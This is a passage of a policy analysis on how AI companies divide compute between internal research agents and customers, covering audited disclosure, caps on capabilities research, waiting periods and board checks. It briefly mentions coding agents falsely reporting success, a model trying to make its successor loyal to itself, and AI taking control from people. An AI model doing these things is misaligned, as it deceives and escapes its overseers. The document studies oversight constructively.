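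The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates in December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls.

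By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan lists SpaceX as the sixth company because xAI is now part of it.

An auditor could supply the independent check that Kwon and Casper found missing in the state laws, but the audits' value will depend on details the December commitments leave open. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five commitments mentions compute or requires the auditor to examine unreleased models. If Marlow signed the accord, it could hire an auditor on time and limit the audit to the model it sells. A more demanding audit could compare Marlow's confidential risk summaries with its records of what agents did.

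### The rules applied to Marlow

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover the unreleased model? | What Marlow would have to provide | Compute figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | Yes | Training plans, security measures and test results, to the federal government | Total power of each very large cluster |
| Commerce proposal of 2024 | Not adopted before the order's revocation | Yes | Quarterly notice of large training runs and clusters, to Commerce | Whether Marlow passes each threshold |
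| US order of June 2026 | In force, but voluntary | No, unless Marlow plans to release it | Nothing | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Disputed | If covered, notice to the Commission and a description of safety procedures | Compute used to train the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes | A public framework; confidential risk summaries and incident reports, to the Office of Emergency Services | None, beyond passing 10^26 operations |
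| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably | Much the same as in California, plus a disclosure statement, to the Department of Financial Services | None so far, though the office can require more information |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Proposed in 2025 | Yes, but the ban applies only to release | Code, data and the model on request, to the Energy Department | No routine figure |
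| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Unclear | Independent evaluation | None reported |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Apparently not, unless Marlow wants to release it | An application for approval before release | None reported |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Access for government evaluators | Possible, if the regulator limits inputs |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Not specified | An outside auditor, a safety team and internal standards, if Marlow signs | None |

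Marlow therefore has a firm legal duty to report risks from its best model only to California, and soon to New York as well. Neither state will learn from those reports that 70% of Marlow's compute is used internally.

### Why training compute can't replace the internal share

An official who estimated internal use from the figures that some rules do require would get a result far too low, as with OpenAI's training runs in 2024. Suppose the EU knows that Marlow's best model took 5 × 10^26 operations to train, and also learns that Marlow has 1 million H100e. At the speed and utilisation given earlier, the training took about 19.5 million chip-days. Marlow's fleet provides 365 million chip-days a year, so the run accounts for about 5% of annual capacity, whereas Marlow uses 70% internally.

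Marlow's agents alone could use more compute than the training run without affecting the company's position under any training threshold. If 200,000 H100e ran agents for a year at 10% utilisation, using 8-bit operations, they would perform:

200,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.10 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 operations

That is twelve times the American threshold. None of it counts towards the threshold unless it forms part of training or modifying a model.

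Financial disclosure has come closer than AI regulation to revealing a company's internal share, since the 73% estimate for Anthropic rests on a securities filing.

Laws have good reason to use absolute amounts and risks instead of shares. A legal duty that began when internal AI took up half of a company's computing would cover a tiny start-up with no customers but not a very large company at 45%. However, the current rules measure the wrong amount for this purpose, because they count the compute used to create a model but not how much the company then runs it.

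Kwon and Casper discuss a threshold that would measure this directly. Legal duties would begin once an internal system's cumulative inference compute reached a set limit. If the limit were 10^27 operations, Marlow's agents would reach it in about ten months. A start-up running agents on 1,000 H100e at the same utilisation would use only about 6 × 10^24 in a year. Kwon and Casper point out that this threshold would be easier to verify than a judgement about whether internal use is "extensive", but might not track risk well. A million routine software repairs could use more compute than one dangerous experiment.

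The threshold would also need records that separate internal inference from customers' use. No current rule requires companies to keep them, and existing proposals for reporting compute allocation would rely at first on companies' cooperation.

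## Disclosing and auditing how compute is used

Anthropic voluntarily published part of its compute allocation in September 2026. The figures show how the company divided its research compute during one week and exclude compute used to serve customers. Two months later, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published a detailed proposal for verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD). These audited reports would cover all of a company's compute, so they would reveal the share used internally.

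### Anthropic's figures for one week in July

Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家 reports that Anthropic considers this estimate conservative because it excludes work that advances both safety and capabilities, and the compute that runs safety classifiers. Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so 6% of the compute could support more than 6% of the research.

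Accounts differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development took 12% of Anthropic's research compute, while IT之家 reports that safety work took 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. The EconoTimes version seems likelier because the same article says Anthropic discussed two possible rules, one reserving compute for safety and the other limiting the share available to AI research agents. A company considering those rules would want to know what share each use currently takes.

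On either version, Anthropic probably failed the system test that week, meaning that AI agents used or directed less than half of its compute. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 suggest that research took at most about 73% of its compute. If agents drove 12% of that, they accounted for about 9% of the total. The version in IT之家 gives only an upper limit. Safety work within AI-driven research can't exceed all of the safety work, so

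**12% × AI-driven share of research compute ≤ 6%**

The AI-driven share is therefore at most one half, or about 57% with the most favourable rounding. That 57% would be about 41% of all Anthropic's compute. Agents working outside research would raise both figures. The conclusion also fails if Anthropic counted only the compute that ran the agents and left out the experiments they launched.

Neither percentage reveals the internal share, because both are measured within the research budget. Safety could take 6% of research compute at a company that uses 20% of its chips for research or at one that uses 90%. The omission matters even to someone who cares only about safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving compute from customers to safety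 research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but moving it from capabilities research delays them. The delay gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait longer for better models.

Suppose a company with 100 units of compute in use doubles its safety research from 4 units to 8.

| | Capabilities research | Safety research | Customers | Safety as a share of research | Internal share |
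| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 60 | 4 | 36 | 6.3% | 64% |
| Extra units come from customers | 60 | 8 | 32 | 11.8% | 68% |
| Extra units come from capabilities research | 56 | 8 | 36 | 12.5% | 64% |

A metric like Anthropic's rises to about 12% in both cases, so an outsider couldn't tell whether capabilities research had slowed.

One week is also a short sample. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards its measurements as prototypes, and that comparing laboratories would require common methods and independent verification. Still, Wheatley quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

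### From a log to a published breakdown

Dean and Larsen set out the detailed version of VCAD. The company starts by building a database of all the compute it uses. Every entry records the type of chip, the number of GPU-hours and the time window. The other details depend on the kind of job:

| Job | Who is responsible | What else the log records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job, if any; agents and jobs that it started |
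| Serving customers | The customer's account | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the conversation feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The staff account | The same details, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and which jobs it monitors |

The log has no transcripts for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement, because the company doesn't keep the text of their conversations. An auditor can see how much compute these customers used but not what they used it for.

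Next, the company converts its different chips into one unit, such as H100e. The conversion ratios can decide whether a company is past the majority threshold. Suppose a company uses 600,000 Trainium2-hours for research and 400,000 H100-hours for customers. If it rates a Trainium2 at 0.66 of an H100, based on peak speed, its internal share is just under 50%. If it also gives some weight to memory and rates the chip at 0.8, the share is 55%. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios. Outsiders could then redo the calculation if they also knew which chips were used for which work.

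The company would then use both AI and people to decide which jobs count as capabilities research. Any job that makes models more capable counts, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, data generation, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports this work.

Idle compute is estimated separately. An auditor would have reason to check it closely, because a company could hide research by recording the chips used for it as idle. Busy chips draw much more electricity than idle ones, so a data centre's power records could expose a large discrepancy.

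Finally, the company publishes its breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of the method, the discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities research. Projects that use more compute are more likely to enter the sample. If a fraction *f* of the compute in this category is mislabelled, the probability that at least one mislabelled project appears is

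**1 − (1 − f)^30**

A single sample has a 96% chance of including a mislabelled project when a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, and a 45% chance when a fiftieth is. Even in the second case, a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include one. Someone would still have to recognise it from the company's short description.

Dean and Larsen want the report to appear where false statements carry a penalty. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. The second step seems necessary for the largest companies, because SB 53's fines are small. Executives who faced real liability would also have a reason to check the figures themselves, in case their staff could be misleading them.

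### The internal share in the sample disclosure

Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, which gave an internal share of 73%, describes a hypothetical company. The chart shows 19% for serving customers and 2% for conversations that the company later uses for training, and the result depends slightly on whether the customers' portion includes that 2%.

The chart's slices add up to 100% only if this 2% is counted separately from the 19%, so customers take 21% in all. The accompanying definition calls the 2% a subset of customer use, which could also mean that it is already included in the 19%. The proposal adds the same 2% to the 64% to get its headline figure of 66% for capabilities research.

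| Treatment of the 2% | Internal points | Points in use | Internal share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate from the 19%, counted as customer use | 68 | 93 | 73% |
| Separate from the 19%, counted as research | 70 | 93 | 75% |
| Already inside the 19% | 68 | 91 | 75% |

The first row follows the earlier rule and counts customers' conversations as external. Dean and Larsen have good reason to count the same conversations toward capabilities, because they are measuring what makes models more capable. The choice matters little in this example, because every version is far above one half.

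Dean and Larsen give a second example, in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities research. Capabilities research takes 19%, other research 11%, customers 51%, classifiers 11% and idle chips 7%. These add up to 99%, and the headline figure for capabilities is 20%, so one point of customer conversations again appears to be counted separately. Excluding idle chips, the internal share is 30 out of 93, or 32%.

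The label "other research" can also mislead. Dean and Larsen divide internal inference into capabilities and safety, and define safety as whatever has no significant effect on capabilities. A sales team's agent that drafts invoices would therefore count as safety. This doesn't change the internal share, but a reader who took the category to mean safety research would overestimate how much of that research the company does.

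### What counts as capabilities research

No definition will cleanly separate capabilities research from everything else. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that gives a workable basis for limiting such research. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies rework or rename projects to escape it. Reasonable experts should also mostly agree on how to apply it, even when they disagree about how useful a project is.

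The simplest definition that meets these requirements would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they want companies to be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because they think giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information. Their definition therefore makes exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development. They would drop either exception if it proved too hard to apply.

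Westover and Sheffield prefer to count doubtful projects as capabilities research, because a company that gets one capabilities project wrongly exempted learns that it can move more research under the same label. Wrongly counting a safety project may lead the company to do less of that project. They also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This makes the definition easier to apply, although an idea worked out on a whiteboard can matter more than many experiments.

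For safety, a team might train a model to report when it has failed a task, since coding agents sometimes falsely report success. But a model that can detect its failures can try again, so it will probably complete more tasks. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, all of this compute counts as capabilities research. If the team's work accounts for one of the four percentage points listed as other research in the sample disclosure, reclassifying it raises capabilities research from 64% to 65%. The internal share stays at 73%, because the work is internal whatever its purpose.

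Suppose a team adapts a model to fill in one hospital chain's forms. This looks like narrow product development, and it counts as external when calculating the internal share because a client wanted it. If the company later adds the training examples to the data for its next general model, the work has helped to improve capabilities. An auditor could discover this by finding the same dataset in the log entries for both jobs, and should then reclassify the original work as capabilities research. The original work can still count as external when calculating the internal share, with only the later training counted as internal.

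Overcounting does harm in the first case because, under a limit on capabilities research, the honesty project would have to compete for compute with attempts to build a stronger model. A company might drop the project in favour of safety work that has no commercial use. Gan finds little disadvantage in committing to a fixed division of compute before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless safety work also advances capabilities. Much of it plausibly does, so reporting the overlap as its own category would be useful. Anthropic could have done this in September, since it had to identify such work to leave it out of the 6%.

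### What an auditor has to establish

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using other compute they can't see. An auditor could check the allocation by choosing jobs from the log and comparing their labels with the code, datasets and people involved. Checking for other compute requires evidence from outside the log, such as rental contracts, suppliers' invoices and electricity use.

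A modest amount of missing compute can change the result. If a company reports 45 units of internal use and 55 of external use, its internal share is 45%. If it omitted 10 units of internal research, the true share is 55 out of 110, or 50%. An auditor could check every job in the log correctly and still miss the omitted research.

An auditor could start with contracts, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that by 3 November Anthropic had not filed its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft with its securities filing, although SEC rules require companies to disclose such contracts. The auditor could read them in confidence. If suppliers confirmed how many chips they had delivered, the auditor would have a total that didn't depend on the developer's records.

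Even a complete list of chips can miss research done elsewhere. Lifland notes that a company could use another developer's public models for its own research, or have its own public models do research under the guise of customer use and then bring that research in. In the first case, the compute counts toward the other developer's total as serving a customer. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly that they aren't using outside compute or misclassifying capabilities research, so that a company doing either would have to make a false statement.

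Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under a limit would have strong reasons to evade it. They argue that with additional measures, an auditor could keep the error to about 6% even then. That figure is their estimate for a proposed system, and no trial audit supports it. They also published quickly and write that they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

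If the 6% error means six percentage points of a company's compute, an audit would be accurate enough for some purposes. In the sample disclosure, the internal share could be anywhere from 67% to 80%, and the company would be past the threshold at any point in that range. An audit with the same error couldn't have shown whether OpenAI's internal share was above or below one half in 2025. It would also be a weak basis for enforcing a tight limit, since a company allowed to use 20% of its compute for capabilities research might actually use 26%, nearly a third more.

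For now, auditors would have to work mainly with records, interviews and inspections. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools for checking what data centres are running aren't ready to deploy. The survey is about verifying an international treaty, where each side expects the other to cheat. A company that has agreed to an audit can give the auditor far more help, so VCAD could begin before those tools are ready.

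### Incentives to relabel work

A company can improve its figures without anyone lying outright. Many projects have more than one purpose, and each team can choose the description that suits the company. Suppose that projects using a tenth of the capabilities compute in the sample disclosure, or 6.4 percentage points of the total, could plausibly pass as safety work, and every team chooses that label. Reported capabilities research falls from 64% to 57.6%, which looks like a small change, but other research rises from 4% to 10.4%, 2.6 times its true size.

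Small categories such as safety research are therefore the easiest to inflate. Anthropic's 6% is more credible because its strict counting rule leaves out dual-purpose work, and including that work would be the easiest way to raise the number. If companies later had to devote a minimum share of compute to safety, they would have a reason to count more generously.

The internal share is harder to manipulate. Moving work from capabilities to safety doesn't change it, so a company would have to disguise research as customer service or hide it completely. To lower its share from 73% to one half, the sample company would have to report 21.5 points of research as customer use, which would double the customers' portion. The auditor could compare that portion with the number of tokens the company billed, though free use has no bills to check. A company already close to one half could get below it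 much more easily.

Companies' incentive to relabel compute depends on the consequences of the figures they report. While disclosure is voluntary and no limit applies, a company gains little from cheating beyond a better reputation. This is a reason to start audits before governments adopt limits, so that auditors can learn what an ordinary log looks like while companies have less reason to distort it. But a low error rate in the first few years would be weak evidence of how the system would perform under a limit.

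### Trade secrets, cost and independence

If a company published a breakdown every two weeks, rivals could learn when it had begun a large training run, and descriptions of its projects could reveal what it was working on. Publishing after a delay would reduce the first problem. Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, because an auditor can verify figures that only a regulator or another trusted party sees. Companies have shared more sensitive material than this. The evidence in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

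Giving auditors confidential access protects a company's secrets, but the public then has to rely on the auditor's judgement, as it did with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. This is less of a problem for compute allocation, because a company can publish five or six percentages without revealing the code and datasets behind them. Outsiders can already use Anthropic's securities filing to estimate the share of compute it used internally over a half-year, so publishing an audited figure every six months would tell rivals little they couldn't work out themselves.

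The cost of an audit looks manageable for a large developer. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than six minutes. Auditors' salaries and the logging system would add to the cost, but Anthropic already has software that decides which jobs run on which chips. A small developer without such software would find the requirement harder to meet, which is a reason to apply it only above a certain amount of compute.

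Who pays for an investigation is a bigger concern than how much they pay. OpenAI paid for the credits that METR used in that investigation. An investigator who depends on a company for access and computing has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though this doesn't show that the findings were biased. Financial auditors face the same conflict because the companies they examine pay them. But AI auditing has fewer experienced firms and no settled accounting standard for compute, so a company that dislikes one auditor's interpretation can more easily look for another.

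Anthropic plans to use outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. This makes it harder to silence any one organisation, though Anthropic would still decide which ones to invite. Lifland would like governments to support the auditors, which could give the auditors legal access and money that the companies don't control.

Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This should affect compute counts less than tests of what a model can do, because a GPU-hour is the same quantity whichever model runs on the chip. But classifying how the compute is used will get harder as agents start more of the jobs and write more of the descriptions that auditors read.

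Stan reports that California passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. The six companies that signed the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, so they will choose their first auditors before the state has certified any.

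## Limits on internal use and checks inside the company

An audit would show how a company divides its compute but leave the division as it was. The proposal that Dean and Larsen published in November 2026 has a second part that would change it: a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. (The 66% and the 20% both include customers' conversations used for training.)

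Misuse classifiers and other research each rise from 4% to 11%. All three uses grow about 2.7-fold, so in this example the freed chips go to them in their old proportions. The cap doesn't require this split. A company could give all the freed chips to customers, or all of them to safety research, and still comply.

Chips taken from research can still earn money, which reduces the cost of a cap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, calls running existing models for customers the clearest way to do this. The company would need nearly three times its current customer demand to fill the chips in this example, and might have to cut prices to get it. It would lose more later if rivals kept their research going and released better models. A cap therefore does a company much less harm when its rivals are under the same one.

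### Where the estimate of a year comes from

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress in which AI drives its own improvement) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking control from people, and they would use that time to set up something more durable, such as an international agreement.

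The AI Futures Project studies policies like this with a forecasting model. The model starts from one forecaster's median assumptions about progress at full speed, then estimates the effect of giving capabilities research less compute for training, experiments and running agents. In the August version, customers got 70% of compute, safety research 25% and capabilities research 5%. The project also assumed that safety research would produce capability gains worth another 5%.

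Tadepalli's equation for research progress, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute, down from 66%, leaves it with 0.23 times as much compute. If people do all the labour, progress slows to about half its former speed (0.23^0.45). If agents do all of it, and the cap reduces their number in the same proportion, progress slows to 23% of its former speed. The cap therefore slows research more as AI takes over the work. Tadepalli argues that research compute's role in Anthropic's acceleration is a reason to favour rules that restrict such compute.

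The estimate of a year has several weak points. The AI Futures Project's own staff gave median dates from 2027 to 2030 for the full automation of software engineering, and a cap would have a quite different effect if the explosion is months away rather than years. A percentage cap also allows more computing as a company's fleet grows. If the fleet quadruples every year, as OpenAI's roughly did in 2025, 15% of it exceeds 66% of the original fleet after about 13 months.

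The AI Futures Project also concedes that a constant cap creates most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, when extra time is least valuable. Suppose that, at full speed, an early stage in which people do the work would take twelve months, and a later stage in which agents do it would take two. The cap would add about twelve months to the early stage and seven to the later one, by the equation above.

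### When a cap brings the internal share below half

Suppose the company in Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, which has an internal share of 73%, caps its capabilities research at 15%. For simplicity, suppose it also stops training on customers' conversations. The result depends on how the company reallocates the freed 49 percentage points.

| Use of the freed compute | Capabilities research | Other internal use | Customers and misuse checks | Idle | Internal share |
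| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cap | 64 | 4 | 25 | 7 | 73% |
| All to customers | 15 | 4 | 74 | 7 | 20% |
| All left idle | 15 | 4 | 25 | 56 | 43% |
| All to safety research | 15 | 53 | 25 | 7 | 73% |

If everything goes to safety research, the internal share doesn't change. With 7% of this company's chips idle, its internal share falls below half only if its other internal uses stay under 31.5 percentage points. A minimum share for customers is a more reliable way to get below half. The 70% minimum that the AI Futures Project suggested in August would keep the internal share at 30% or less, whatever the company did with the rest.

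A low internal share may not be the right aim, though. In the baseline version of Gan's model, taking extra compute for safety research from customers early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% when the starting risk is lower. The best rule that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. Taking compute from customers, as Gan prefers, would raise the internal share. The figures depend on how quickly safety research turns compute into useful knowledge, which nobody has measured well. A regulator who doubted that this happens quickly would have more reason to want the delay.

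### Ways round a cap

An AI company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with the company's own models, record the work as customer use, and take the data back. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything from their customers. That would close a large loophole, but companies would lose one of their best sources of information about how models fail in ordinary use.

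California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, shows how hard it is to write a cap into law. It would combine a cap with a waiting period from April 2027, and leaves both numbers blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, yet they list serious loopholes:

- It covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with smaller ones.
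- Each developer chooses how to measure its compute, and one with a wide mix of chips has more room to choose a flattering method.
- Start-ups could do research with a large developer's models without using up any of its cap.
- Independent checks on the reported allocation start in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

The exemption for smaller models worries them most, because better algorithms let a new small model outperform an older large one.

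### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. Companies would have to assess risk whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to limits on research compute but prefers blocking models that lack matching safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to build them.

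This is a good argument, because a cap slows careful and careless companies equally. The AI Futures Project argued similarly in August that a company that catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself needs to withdraw that model, and that slowing down is only a partial remedy. But someone has to judge when a model is too dangerous, and that judgment is easier to dispute than an auditor's check of a percentage cap. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power to block but expects disputes over its use because the science of risk assessment is immature.

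Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means and that policymakers will adopt a flawed version if nobody works out a better one. Amodei does propose a specific speed limit, under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait.

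### Anthropic's own delays

Amodei announced several voluntary steps with the essay. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects that include alignment.

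Anthropic separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and had earlier limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Johnson's opening paragraphs do not distinguish the release pause from the training delay, although the two measures restrict different things. The release pause on its own would raise the internal share if it reduced customers' use.

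The last step, which Anthropic calls an experiment, is a short version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable.

The AI Futures Project has estimated each measure's effect. Its figures for the postponement and the waits are medians from its model, with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
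| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
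| 15% cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

The rows are only roughly comparable because their milestones differ, and the group behind the estimates favours caps, but the order is still plausible. A six-week delay shrinks to two or three days because research on algorithms and data continues during it, so the postponed run starts with better methods and makes up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the resulting delay. In the earlier proposal for audited disclosure, Lifland also warned that delaying only training lets unused software progress build up, which could cause a sudden jump later or leak to competitors in the meantime.

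Unlike a cap, a waiting period leaves the internal share unchanged, because researchers can run last month's model on the same chips. It has little effect while models improve slowly but a large effect once they improve quickly, because a model two weeks old is then much further behind. A cap has most of its effect at once. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

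In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway improvement from its dangerous end, as Häggström supposes, the waits would add at most 84 days in total. The criticism is fair if the wait is meant to make that period safe. The wait is more useful as practice for a longer one, because Anthropic has to work out which uses of a model count as capabilities research.

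### China

Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and the same worry applies to any American cap. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from training on American models' outputs and adopting American algorithms.

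Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the more important advantage is in chips, which give the US about nine times China's computing power. If China has 1 unit of computing power and uses 66% of it for capabilities research, that is 0.66 units. The US, capped at 15% of its 9 units, would use 1.35. But several companies share the American total. If five companies split it equally, each would have 0.27 units, and a single Chinese project that pooled the country's chips would be ahead of each of them. Parrack also considers this objection and the possibility that export controls fail.

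If Chinese agents can steal the best American models, racing ahead gives China those models sooner, and the AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while fixing security could lengthen the American lead. Lifland doesn't think any of this would give enough time, because getting the risk very low would take many years and so probably require an agreement with China. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* identifies one source of leverage for such an agreement: frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain.

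### Regulatory capture

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls for a slowdown and acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting AI companies police themselves and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the slowdown.

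Some of Amodei's November proposals don't fit the accusation that his company is seeking shelter from regulation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him proposing that federal law set a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies remain liable for harm even when they comply.

A percentage cap could help incumbents even if nobody intends it to. Under a 15% cap, a company with 2 million H100e keeps 300,000 for capabilities research, while a challenger with 100,000 keeps 15,000 and has little hope of catching up. SB 27 addresses this by exempting developers that spend less than $1 billion a year on frontier research. The AI Futures Project points out that caps have an advantage over risk judgements because a government can't easily use a uniform percentage to punish one company it dislikes. This protection matters after the Department of War's unlawful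 retaliation against Anthropic.

### Who approves large uses of compute

Even without a law, a company's board could require a vote before the internal share, averaged over several months, changes by more than, say, ten percentage points. The accounts of how OpenAI and Google divide their chips name executives, finance staff and an operations team, but mention no board vote. The White House accord asks for a board committee to review safety controls, and that committee could also handle these votes. Whoever appoints the directors could override them. At OpenAI that is the nonprofit foundation, and at Anthropic it is mainly the trust. The directors would also depend on management for the figures unless an auditor supplied them.

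Requiring several people to approve the largest jobs would catch things that a quarterly board meeting can't. Suppose each of three approvers has a 20% chance of letting through a job they should refuse. If they judge independently, all three will approve it only 0.8% of the time, but if they all answer to the executive who wants the job, the chance may be close to 20%. The special vote of Anthropic's founders already works this way, but it covers shareholder matters, not jobs on the company's chips.

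The software that assigns jobs to chips could enforce such a rule, but its administrators could get round it. So could a researcher who split one large job into twenty small ones, unless the rule counted each project's total compute. A high limit would also miss the most worrying projects. A rule that began at 5% of Anthropic's fleet wouldn't apply to a project using 1%, which could run tens of thousands of agents.

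Reserving compute for safety teams has the worst record of these checks, because OpenAI's promise of compute to its Superalignment team left executives free to refuse it. The AI Futures Project would make the reservation a legal minimum, starting at perhaps 5% of all compute and rising to 25%. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, to stop them from using this compute for capabilities. A company that used it to improve its models would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with every rival. The drawback is that researchers might avoid testing their ideas on the company's production code, because publication would leak it, and their work would then be less relevant.

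Anthropic has discussed a rule like this. Its safety work used 6% of its research compute in July, which is probably at most about 4% of all its compute. A 5% minimum would require slightly more than that, and a 25% minimum would require nearly six times as much.

### Access, warnings and shutdown

Wider access to the strongest models would make it harder for a few people to keep them to themselves. According to Johnson, Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to its employees'. The evaluators can see problems but, as far as Anthropic has described their role, can't stop a project. Anthropic entered the arrangement voluntarily and could end it, though a law like the one Amodei proposes would prevent that.

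A waiting period can also widen access. If customers get a new model during the wait, the public uses it before the company's own researchers do, which reverses the usual order. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a nine-month wait, which is long enough for this to happen with most models. Anthropic's 14-day wait is probably too short, particularly while its general releases are on hold.

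Staff who report problems could make all these rules easier to enforce. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with whistleblowers, good protection for them and harsh penalties for companies might be enough to verify a compute cap, though it would prefer auditors. A report is much more likely when more people know about a violation. If each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 92% with 50 people and 23% with five. Replacing staff with agents would therefore weaken this check even if the law protected whistleblowers perfectly. California's SB 53 gives some employees protection that executives can't lawfully override, but fear for their careers may still keep people quiet.

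Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), sets rules for the models themselves. It ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. For now, the code is a statement of intent that Microsoft can rewrite. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it in September, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

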